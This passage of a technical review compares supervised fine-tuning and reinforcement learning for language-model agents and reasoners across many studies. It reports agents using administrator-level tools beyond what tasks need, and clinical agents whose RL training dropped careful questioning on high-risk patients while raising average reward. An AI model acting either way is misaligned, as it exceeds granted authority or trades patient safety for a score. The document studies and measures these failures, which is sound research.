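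A likely explanation is that the model can't recover once every rollout in a group is garbled, because none reaches an answer and there is no successful rollout to reinforce. FactAgent also has a penalty of 0.1 for output that can't be parsed, but this only makes one garbled string less likely and doesn't make any valid action more likely. SFT on well-formed episodes raises the probability of valid actions at the start, so a few bad updates are less likely to push the model into this state. The learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ may also have contributed to the collapses. It was ten times the rate in the InfoAgent and tool-privilege studies described below, and the FactAgent researchers report no runs at a lower rate.

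Direct reinforcement learning scored 1.7 points higher, but a collapse rate of just over 3% would cancel that advantage if collapsed runs ended near zero and nobody restarted them. Restarting them would avoid that loss but take more computation. A full run took 32 hours on eight GPUs, while the supervised stage needed about 19 updates.

### Agents that needed demonstrations to learn

In other studies, the supervised stage also improved the result. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions that require long searches of the live web. Their 14,000 demonstrations came from o3, a stronger OpenAI model, which needed about 20 tool calls per question. GRPO then trained on 5,700 problems with groups of eight rollouts. In this table, the rows for FactAgent and InfoAgent's three benchmarks run from the highest starting accuracy to the lowest:

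| Agent and test | Before training | After RL without SFT | After SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAgent, seven test sets | 34.9% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| InfoAgent, Xbench-DS | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |

The benefit of SFT grows as the starting accuracy falls, as it did for graph problems in G1. InfoAgent reports single scores with no spread over repeated runs, so the gaps of two and three points could be chance. The gap on BrowseComp is more convincing because it comes with a large change in behaviour. The agent with SFT made 33.5 tool calls per question, compared with 9.7 for the agent without it. During training, the agent without SFT learned to search more but often repeated the same query. The agent with SFT tried different queries and repeated itself less as training went on.

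The length of the demonstrations affected how often the model called tools even before reinforcement learning. After SFT on episodes with fewer than ten tool calls, the model made 8.8 calls per BrowseComp question and answered 2.8% correctly. After SFT on longer episodes, it made 37.1 calls and answered 7.1% correctly, but it ran out of context (the amount of text it can process at once) on 80% of the questions.

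The choice of training problems favoured the supervised model. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that this model had solved in one to three of four attempts. If its true success rate on each problem was between 25% and 75%, about 90% or more of its groups of eight attempts would contain both right and wrong answers. The untrained model probably solved far fewer of these problems. If its success rate was 5%, only 34% of its groups would contain both. A fairer comparison would use problems of suitable difficulty for each starting model.

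Reinforcement learning failed entirely without SFT in another study, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which examined agents that use tools with more authority than a task needs, such as an administrator's override for a routine settings change. The researchers built 544 test scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. To teach Qwen models to avoid the powerful tools when they weren't needed, they fine-tuned them on 1,994 demonstrations written by a much larger model and then ran GRPO on 1,199 other prompts. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool unnecessarily fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

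Yang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning on one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Its reward quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while the run that started from a fine-tuned model came close to the maximum reward. They show one training curve for each starting point. They suggest that the original model couldn't write valid tool calls or sustain a conversation with the tools.

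Another possible explanation is that responses in the failed run reached the token limit before the model called a tool. The model writes long reasoning before it acts, and the researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens. The reward was 1 for completing the task with ordinary tools and −1 for turning to a powerful tool too early. An episode that failed without using a powerful tool earned 0.1 minus a small length penalty. A response that hit the cap before calling any tool would therefore earn about 0.02, close to where the failed run's reward settled. If so, SFT may have helped by teaching the model to reason briefly enough to act. A run with a higher cap would distinguish between the two explanations.

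In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, search, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following, in that order. They decided in advance which tasks needed a supervised stage. They ran reinforcement learning directly on mathematics and instruction following, because the base model could already do basic reasoning. For search and customer service, which required tools, they first fine-tuned the model on filtered successful episodes, because the base model didn't produce structured tool calls.

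Before SFT and reinforcement learning on a customer-service task with up to fifteen tools, the model solved 2.0% of a retail test. At that rate, at most 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. After this stage, the model solved 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three runs. Its score on a search benchmark fell from 45.2% to 14.6% over the same stage, so training on one set of tools can impair the use of another. Wang and colleagues combined SFT and reinforcement learning in this stage, so these scores don't separate their effects.

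The four studies differ in what their starting models still had to learn. FactAgent's model was already instruction-trained and could use the new format well enough to answer a third of the questions. Its demonstrations were its own successful episodes, so they could make valid actions more reliable but contained no skill it lacked. InfoAgent's demonstrations came from a stronger model and contained long searches that Qwen3-14B rarely attempted. ACLArena's base model had not learned the tool format. A small set of the model's own episodes may therefore be enough when the main problem is format, but a model that almost never completes the task needs demonstrations of the missing behaviour. This explanation is an inference from different models and tasks, because no study has varied format and difficulty separately.

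### Copying an expert or learning from critiques

The source of the demonstrations can matter as much as whether there are any. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares three starting points for reinforcement learning on the same agent. In its method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), an expert model reviews every step of the agent's own attempts. When it finds a mistake, it writes an explanation and the action the agent should have taken. The agent then trains on its own history, including the mistake, and learns to produce the explanation and the correction.

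CAFT also trains the agent on the steps it got right, but gives them a tenth of the weight, which is a simple way of reweighting demonstrations. CAFT uses the critiques only in training, so at test time the agent acts without help and doesn't criticise itself.

The main task was customer service for an airline and a shop in τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer and a grader checks whether the final database state is correct. The agent was Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and the expert was Gemma 4 31B. On 60 held-out tasks, with 16 attempts at each, the untrained agent succeeded 47.8% of the time. SFT on the expert's own episodes raised this to 53.3%, and CAFT to 60.3%.

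The researchers then ran 300 steps of GRPO once from each of the three models. The model trained to copy the expert earned a higher training reward than the model without SFT, but ended with about the same success rate on held-out tasks. The CAFT model finished about five points above both. After about 60 steps, it had already matched the best result of the run without SFT. At 512 rollouts per step, that saved roughly 123,000 rollouts, but CAFT also required the expert to review every step of 16 attempts at each training task.

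Most of the lead after SFT disappeared during reinforcement learning. CAFT's advantage over the untrained model shrank from 12.5 points to about five, and the 5.5-point advantage from copying the expert vanished. The model with the best score after SFT still finished best. But five points is only three of the 60 tasks, and each starting model was trained only once, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

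The training reward rose but held-out results did not improve, which suggests that the agent overfit to the training tasks. It saw each of the roughly 104 tasks about 92 times during the 300 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that copying the expert's solutions taught the agent patterns tied to those tasks, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened them. CAFT used the same tasks but trained the agent on its own mistakes, which may help more on other tasks.

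The difference may have other causes. The researchers used a learning rate about three times higher for copying the expert than for CAFT, so the model trained to copy the expert may have been overtrained. CAFT's expert also had access to the correct actions and grading criteria, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because CAFT without this information still reached 57.7% after SFT. SFT on the corrected actions alone reached 52.1%, so the written explanations helped at that stage. The researchers didn't run GRPO from that model, so it is unclear whether the explanations also provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

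On a second benchmark, WebShop, copying an expert made agents less successful even though every action was valid. The agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, and the test covered 100 requests with 16 attempts at each. The expert succeeded on 53.1% of requests, but copying it lowered Nemotron's success rate from 24.3% to 15.0%, and two small Gemma models lost even more. The agents that copied the expert had learned to explore as it did but not when to stop, so they often searched until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. CAFT raised Nemotron's success rate on the same test to 58.9%. The researchers didn't run reinforcement learning on WebShop, but the agent that copied the expert would have given GRPO fewer successes to reinforce than the untrained one.

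### How reinforcement learning eroded careful questioning

SFT can also teach a safety habit that later reinforcement learning weakens. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on simulated clinical decisions. In one task, the agent receives a request to refill a prescription. Before it decides, it can ask about findings from a list of 12, such as declining kidney function, but it has at most ten turns. Its reward is

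R = U − 0.03n,

where U depends on the decision and the patient's hidden risk, and n is the number of questions. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81.

SFT on 800 example conversations taught the agent to ask before deciding. The researchers then ran 60 steps of GRPO in two versions. One used only the reward above. The other added credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk. The test had 60 cases, of which seven were high-risk, with 12 attempts at each case. Every model was scored with the original reward, and each training method had one seed:

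| Model | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.386 | +0.151 | 2.2 |
| After SFT | +0.318 | +0.195 | 2.8 |
| After SFT, then RL on the outcome | +0.431 | +0.032 | 1.3 |
| After SFT, then RL with credit for questions | +0.415 | +0.043 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the overall average reward but lowered the high-risk average to below that of the untrained model. With outcome-only training, the seven high-risk cases lost 0.163 each, or 1.1 points in total, while the other 53 cases gained about 0.15 each, or 7.9 points. A developer who saw only the overall average would have concluded that the agent had improved.

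The penalty for asking questions can make a safety check lower the average reward. Suppose a question changes the decision only for high-risk patients, who made up 11.7% of the test cases. Asking it subtracts 0.03 from the reward for every patient, so it raises the average only if the changed decision adds more than 0.03 / 0.117, or about 0.26, to the reward for each high-risk patient. Training will tend to remove checks that add less. However, lower question penalties directly accounted for only 0.045 per case, or about 40% of the overall gain. The rest must have come from different decisions, mostly in ordinary cases.

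The reward formula explains only part of the loss. Murphy and Saenz calculated the best possible policy for the same reward, and it asked considerably more questions than the trained agents did. The agents had therefore also dropped questions that would have increased their total reward.

GRPO itself may encourage this. It compares rollouts for the same patient, and most patients are not high-risk. If all eight rollouts for a low-risk patient reach the correct decision, four after two questions and four after three, their rewards differ by only 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so saving one question produces as strong an update as a serious difference in outcome would. The benefit of asking an extra question appears only in the rarer groups of rollouts for high-risk patients, and only if some of those rollouts ask it.

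Giving the agent credit for useful questions delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the agent trained with this credit averaged +0.205 on high-risk cases, while the agent trained only on outcomes had fallen to −0.007. Further training removed the difference. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 didn't preserve the behaviour either.

After reinforcement learning, the agents could still act carefully but did so less often. A measure like pass@k would not have shown this decline, because in all seven high-risk cases at least one of the 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward, both before and after training.

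Seven cases and one seed are too few to measure the size of the decline reliably, and the patients and rewards are artificial. A separate diagnosis task gives some support for the general pattern. On that task, outcome-only reinforcement learning without SFT raised average reward over three seeds from +0.251 to +0.285, but lowered it from +0.160 to +0.098 on high-risk cases, of which there were only two.

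Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a gap left by SFT. For the diagnosis task, they removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the supervised data. The resulting model averaged +0.337 over 200 test cases but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. Reinforcement learning with credit for useful questions raised the high-risk average to +0.092. The agent avoided the worst outcomes more often, but the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts was nearly optimal fell from 100% to 14%. This experiment also had only one seed. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk examples, the supervised model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reinforce.

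## Short solutions, long traces and imitated reasoning

The content of the demonstrations also matters for models that write a single answer. In mathematics, the main choice is between short solutions, which lead directly to the answer, and long traces, which include attempted approaches, checks and corrections. Before DeepSeek-R1, developers who ran reinforcement learning usually fine-tuned on short solutions first.

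### A lower ceiling after short solutions

To test the older practice, Zeng and colleagues in *SimpleRL-Zoo* fine-tuned the base model Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions to problems from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They then ran GRPO from the base model and from checkpoints saved after 100 and 500 steps of SFT.

The fine-tuned models started with much higher accuracy, but the run from the base model ended with higher accuracy and longer answers. The fine-tuned models' shortfall was larger with 500 steps of SFT than with 100.

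Zeng and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they give exact scores for a second experiment with the same base model. This time they fine-tuned it on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, in batches of 512 examples. The table gives the best results within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, with the average taken over six mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT steps before RL | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
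|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 2.1 |

Most of the harm came early. Twenty steps, or about 10,000 examples, lowered the final average by 5 points, while going from 1,000 steps to 4,000 changed almost nothing. The losses were larger on harder problems. After 4,000 steps, the GSM8K score was only 4 points lower, but the score on AMC, a competition for school students, had more than halved. Reinforcement learning still helped every model, as they all finished above the base model's average of 27.6 before any training.

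The gap between 0 and 10 steps is too small to rely on. The base model's AIME score of 16.7% comes from one attempt per problem, and the same trained model averaged 13.1% over 32 attempts. Using the 13.1% average would cut the gap from 1.4 points to 0.8.

Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the reasoning in the models' answers to olympiad problems. When reinforcement learning started from the base model, checking and backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails) rose from almost no answers to about half. When it started after 100 steps of SFT on the short solutions, checking, backtracking and enumeration (working through cases one by one) all peaked at lower levels. When it started after 500 steps, checking and enumeration declined late in the run.

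SFT on direct solutions probably lowers the probability of phrases that begin a check. With the usual clipping, reinforcement learning can raise a rare token's probability by about 20% per iteration, so a phrase that SFT has made ten times rarer needs at least 13 iterations to recover. That would delay checking but not prevent it over 100 iterations. A more lasting obstacle may be that short solutions already earn rewards on many problems, so reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers that rarely contain a check. This explanation is an inference that Zeng and colleagues did not test.

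Each iteration sampled 8,192 answers, so the fine-tuned models had about 820,000 rollouts to catch up. A developer who can run only a few iterations might still prefer to start from a fine-tuned model, because these models led early in training.

### Long traces and later gains

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared short and long demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 7,500 MATH training problems, they sampled many long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and many short solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. They kept only the correct ones.

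SFT on long traces raised accuracy on MATH-500 above 70% with 3.5 billion tokens of data, and the score was still rising. With short solutions, accuracy stayed below 55%, and increasing the data from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points. PPO then added more than 3 points to the models trained on long traces, which already scored higher, and almost nothing to those trained on short solutions.

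The two sets of demonstrations differ in teacher as well as length, so this comparison can't show that length made the difference. Another experiment used long traces from two sources. Yeo and colleagues constructed some by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which normally writes short solutions, to clarify the problem, break it down and solve it in steps, while o1-mini added reflections. They distilled the others from QwQ-32B-Preview, and used about 200,000 examples of each kind:

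| Benchmark | Constructed, SFT | Constructed, SFT then RL | Distilled, SFT | Distilled, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| TheoremQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, 1,000 questions | 18.1 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 34.6 |

Reinforcement learning helped both models by similar amounts on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, but on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems, it helped only the model trained on distilled traces. Inserting reflections at set points therefore did not reproduce the benefit of a reasoning model's own traces. AIME scores were too low to compare.

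Long traces also made reinforcement learning less stable. When the reward depended only on the final answer, responses grew until they reached the 16,000-token limit. Accuracy then fell, at times to nearly zero. Yeo and colleagues stabilised training with a reward that favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong. They also had to penalise repetition, because the model began to fill its responses to hard problems with repeated text.

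### Reasoning habits and wrong answers

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a trace's length from that of its content, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen's answers already contained far more checking and backtracking, so Gandhi and colleagues tested whether adding these behaviours to Llama would close the gap.

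Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Countdown traces with particular reasoning habits, and Llama was fine-tuned on them before the PPO training was repeated. With traces that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. With either of two control datasets, one with no reasoning and one with placeholder tokens of the same length as the full traces, Llama reached only 30–35%, about the same as without SFT. Longer answers alone therefore brought no benefit.

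Another dataset kept the reasoning habits but included only traces with wrong final answers. It prepared Llama for reinforcement learning just as well as the dataset with correct solutions did.

The correctness of the final answer is therefore a poor measure of a demonstration's quality when reinforcement learning follows. Most of a long trace shows the model how to search, and reinforcement learning later rewards the searches that succeed. A failed Countdown trace can still contain sound arithmetic and good decisions. If the target is 32, for example, calculating 30 + 4 = 34 and rejecting the result as too high is useful even if the trace never reaches 32.

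Reinforcement learning can also strengthen some of the habits a model learned in fine-tuning and weaken others. When Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama four habits together, PPO strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became less common. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance which habits will be useful, as long as the demonstrations include them.

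Countdown suits trial and error and requires little knowledge, so the result may not hold for other subjects. Wrong demonstrations in medicine or history could teach false facts, and a reward for the final answer might not remove them. Other evidence does support judging demonstrations by more than their final answer. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which disrupting the structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content, and another in which selecting traces for relevant and coherent steps improved performance. These findings concern SFT data quality in general, so a developer would still need to test such data with reinforcement learning.

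### Copied reasoning in vision-language models

Demonstrations with correct answers can also be harmful. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They built a dataset of 126,413 reasoning traces about images. Because DeepSeek-R1 can't process images, GPT-4o described each one, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace from the description. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases that referred to the description, and an automatic check discarded traces with wrong answers.

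SFT on these traces lowered performance even before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8 on six mathematics benchmarks with images before SFT, 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 traces, and 12.7 after SFT on the full set.

Chen and colleagues then ran GRPO on two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, with and without SFT on 25,000 traces:

| Starting model | Average after RL without SFT | Average after SFT, then RL |
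|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |

The instruction-tuned model had averaged 28.8 before either stage. SFT followed by reinforcement learning therefore left it 9 points worse than no further training.

In runs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reward at the start of reinforcement learning was a poor guide to the final reward. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 traces rose from about 0.20 to only about 0.35, while the model without SFT rose from 0.05 to about 0.5. The fine-tuned model also wrote the longest answers. It probably had an early advantage because the SFT data and the reinforcement learning problems came from the same sources.

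Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to "pseudo reasoning paths". In their view, the model copies the hesitant, wordy style of an expert's reasoning without the ability behind it, and this then restricts what it explores. Their data gives little reason to blame self-correction phrases in particular. The main SFT set excluded traces with such phrases but still caused large losses. Training on a separate set of 55,000 traces that contained them gave an average of 21.3, almost the same as training on 25,000 traces without them.

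Other features of the demonstrations could explain the harm. The traces described reasoning from a text, while the model had to reason from a picture. For the smaller SFT sets, Chen and colleagues also chose answers to which their models gave low probability, and training on such answers changes a model the most. The reinforcement learning was also short. Their main runs without SFT took 49 steps, enough to use each problem about once, and a longer run might have undone more of the harm.

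*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) reports a less negative effect of SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across five benchmarks, SFT on long traces improved accuracy on hard questions but reduced it on easy ones, where the answers became needlessly wordy. Reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. No combination of the two methods kept the full benefits of both, and Yu and colleagues note that several, including SFT followed by reinforcement learning, could do worse than reinforcement learning alone. Whether SFT appears to help may therefore depend on how many hard questions a benchmark contains.

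### Harm without any reasoning to copy

Imitated reasoning can't explain every case, because SFT can also weaken later training when the demonstrations contain no reasoning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simple jigsaw puzzles, in which the model had to say how two pieces of an image fit together. One version reasoned before answering and learned from sampled traces that led to correct answers. The other answered directly, so its demonstrations contained only the answer. The scores are averages over four other visual benchmarks, which test skills such as counting and judging positions:

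| Training on puzzles | With reasoning | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| SFT only | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| RL only | 60.9 | 73.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 58.9 | 69.9 |

For direct answers, starting with SFT reduced the gain on other tasks from 3.6 points to 0.3. The differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful, but both versions of the model show the same pattern.

SFT may have left reinforcement learning with too little to learn from. A model that guesses on a puzzle with two possible answers is right 50% of the time, so 99% of its groups of eight rollouts contain both right and wrong answers. SFT can't raise that share much, and if it raised accuracy to 97%, only 22% of groups would still be mixed. Running reinforcement learning on harder puzzles after SFT would test this explanation.

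The experiment also complicates Chen and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning produces genuine reasoning while SFT produces only an imitation of it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the model's reasoning matched its final answer. During reinforcement learning without SFT, the model's answers became more accurate, but its reasoning became less consistent with them.

A study of robot control found an effect that depended on the type of test. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They kept the main model fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. All runs used a model that had already learned from a few demonstrations, so "without SFT" here means without a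 further 2,000. The table gives success rates:

| Training | Familiar scenes | Changed visuals | Changed language | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| RL without SFT, 1 million steps | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| SFT, then RL, 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| RL guided by the SFT model, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| RL without SFT, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |

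After a million steps, the model that started from SFT was ahead of the one trained with plain reinforcement learning, except on tests that required the robot to act differently. On those tests, it had improved by only 5 points since SFT and was 16 points behind. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter already fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder to change through reinforcement learning.

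The guided run supports this. It began with a new adapter and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model for the first 100,000 steps. The penalty then weakened and disappeared at 300,000 steps. The run relied on the same demonstrations but succeeded on 79% of the tests with changed actions, so their content was probably not the main obstacle. It also approached the results of plain reinforcement learning with half as many steps, which makes temporary guidance a promising alternative to an SFT start in this setting.

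Each configuration had only one or two training seeds, so these differences are uncertain. With a much weaker penalty, guided training averaged 52% on all the changed tests, compared with 64% for plain reinforcement learning. Such a weak penalty should make little difference, so random variation between runs may be large.

### Length, habits, teachers and the base model

Trace length alone is a weak explanation for how supervised fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder traces were long but useless, while other models trained on short traces have learned to write longer ones. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), models trained on short traces for a path-finding task on graphs could not look far enough ahead to avoid wrong paths, but they sometimes recovered by backtracking and produced correct traces longer than any in their training data. Reinforcement learning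 made these longer solutions standard. Short demonstrations may therefore be less limiting when the model still produces some successful long answers by accident.

Yu and colleagues also report that accuracy can fall when traces are too long or too short. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models, so a single target length for all demonstrations would suit some problems badly.

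The evidence for reasoning habits is stronger, because Gandhi and colleagues changed them directly and controlled for length. Habits could also explain why Qwen and Llama improved so differently from similar starting scores. Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since checking became rarer in the runs that reached lower accuracy. But habits can't explain the jigsaw model that answered without reasoning.

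The teacher's effect is hard to separate from that of other factors, such as the length of the demonstrations. Yeo and colleagues used different teachers for long and short demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues used a teacher that couldn't see the images. A stronger teacher is also not always better. Yu and colleagues describe work in which teachers that reasoned directly towards a conclusion produced better training data than those that explored many branches. To isolate the effect of length, one teacher would have to write a short and a long solution to each problem, and the models trained on the two sets would then need the same reinforcement learning.

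The strength of the base model helps explain the conflicting results. In earlier experiments on vision-language models, Yu and colleagues found that SFT helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak, and could hurt it when the base model was strong. Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their instruction-tuned model scored higher than the base version after reinforcement learning alone and lost more from SFT.

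Separate studies of mathematics also suggest that demonstrations that would limit a strong model can still greatly improve a weak one. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, reinforcement learning without SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 13.6% to only 23.0%. SFT on Yeo and colleagues' short solutions brought the same base model to a little under 55%, even though later reinforcement learning added almost nothing. For Mistral-Small-24B, reinforcement learning alone reached 70.6%, and 4,000 steps of general SFT beforehand reduced that to 52.0%. The studies used different data and amounts of training, so the size of the contrast is only a rough guide.

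A short trial of reinforcement learning would test whether a base model is strong enough to skip SFT more directly than a benchmark score or a check for visible reasoning habits. Scores alone aren't enough, because Qwen and Llama started with similar scores on Countdown, but only Qwen regularly used the habits that reinforcement learning could build on. A model without visible habits may still be able to skip SFT. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work at first and learned to do so without SFT.

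If that trial fails, easier problems may help as much as demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues found that training Mistral-7B on hard MATH problems collapsed because the model rarely earned a reward. With GSM8K and the easiest MATH problems, its average score rose from 5.3 to 18.6 without any SFT. They also found that penalising answers in the wrong format made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, so a trial may also fail because the reward's format requirements are too strict.

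## Why the best-scoring supervised model may be the wrong one to train further

A developer often has several supervised models but can run reinforcement learning on only one or two. The obvious choice is the model with the best benchmark score. According to Kang and colleagues, companies often give supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning to separate teams, and each team optimises its own scores. In a study that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, they trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters to test whether a better score after SFT leads to a better final model.

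### Two ways to vary the supervised stage

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen3-4B on long mathematical reasoning traces. They then ran GRPO for three epochs, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Scores are pass@1, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks and 64 attempts per problem.

In the first kind of comparison, all demonstrations come from one source, but the models differ in how many different examples they see, for how many epochs, and in some runs at what learning rate. Developers face this choice after settling on a dataset. In the second kind, every model is trained the same way for one epoch, but on different demonstrations. Some models learn from the shortest traces in the collection, others from the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

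For each supervised model, the researchers ran reinforcement learning at least four times, tested several checkpoints and reported the best result. This keeps one unlucky run from making a good supervised model look bad. It also slightly favours models whose results vary a lot, because the best of several variable runs tends to be high.

### Higher before reinforcement learning, lower after it

Model rankings reversed most clearly when training repeated the same examples too many times. Training for eight epochs on the same examples instead of two took four times the compute and gave a higher score after SFT, but a worse model after reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama runs, models trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples scored 5 points higher on MATH-500 after SFT than models trained on more varied data, but about 6 points lower after reinforcement learning.

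A little repetition was useful, however. In most experiments, training for two epochs on half of the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. A higher score after SFT therefore went with a higher score after reinforcement learning at first, and became misleading only as training continued.

Training on short traces caused a similar reversal. Models trained on the shortest examples improved faster during SFT than models trained on random ones, but scored significantly lower after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short traces are close to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little of the reasoning it needs later. Many methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples because developers judge the methods by the model's score after SFT.

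On Qwen3-4B, every selection of data greatly raised the score after SFT. Only the longest traces and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short traces also improved the final model. The other selections made it worse.

For Llama models trained with different settings, a linear fit on the score after SFT still explained 43% of the variation in the final score. But a higher score can come from solving fewer problems more reliably. Suppose one model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 70% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the others. The first has the higher pass@1, at 40% compared with 35%. If reinforcement learning only makes occasional successes reliable, the first stays at 40% and the second rises to 50%.

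### Predicting the final score

In this example, pass@64 would identify the better starting model. Kang and colleagues tested it as a predictor, along with held-out SFT loss. They measured how well each predictor ranked the supervised models with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one:

| What varied | Model | Supervised models | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out SFT loss |
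|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Training settings | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of data | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 | Not applicable |
| Choice of data | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 | Not applicable |

Predicting the final score is harder than predicting the ranking. The researchers fitted a straight line to half of the supervised models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. Among Mistral models trained with different settings, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 explained 57% and held-out loss explained 79%. These percentages changed greatly depending on which models the researchers used for the fit. Among models trained on different data, pass@64 explained 98% of the variation for Mistral and 92% for Llama.

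The four rows cover only 55 supervised models, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The correlations in the last two rows are also averages over three SFT budgets. For Mistral, that leaves about four models per budget, and a random ranking of four models would be perfect one time in 24. Pass@64 ranked the models better than pass@1 did in all six combinations of model and budget, which is more convincing.

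The researchers measured pass@64 on the same seven benchmarks as the final score, so the results don't show whether pass@64 also predicts performance on other subjects or on tasks such as programming.

The prediction tests also excluded Qwen3-4B because its final scores were similar whichever SFT it had received, which left little to predict. But some of the clearest failures of pass@1 came from this model, and the appendix reports data selections that significantly lowered its final score. Including it would have been a useful test of whether pass@64 could warn against those selections.

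Other studies support the use of pass@k but suggest that it is incomplete. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the pretraining stage and found that a higher pass@k beforehand generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds the reward that each behaviour earns. It borrows an equation from population genetics, in which the change in a behaviour per batch is

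c · π · A.

Here π is how common the behaviour is after SFT, A is its advantage (how much better than average it scores), and c is a constant fitted to one completed run. A rare behaviour can grow if its advantage is large, but even a common one stays as it is without an advantage. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, better than predictions from pass@k alone.

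### Why held-out loss cannot compare datasets

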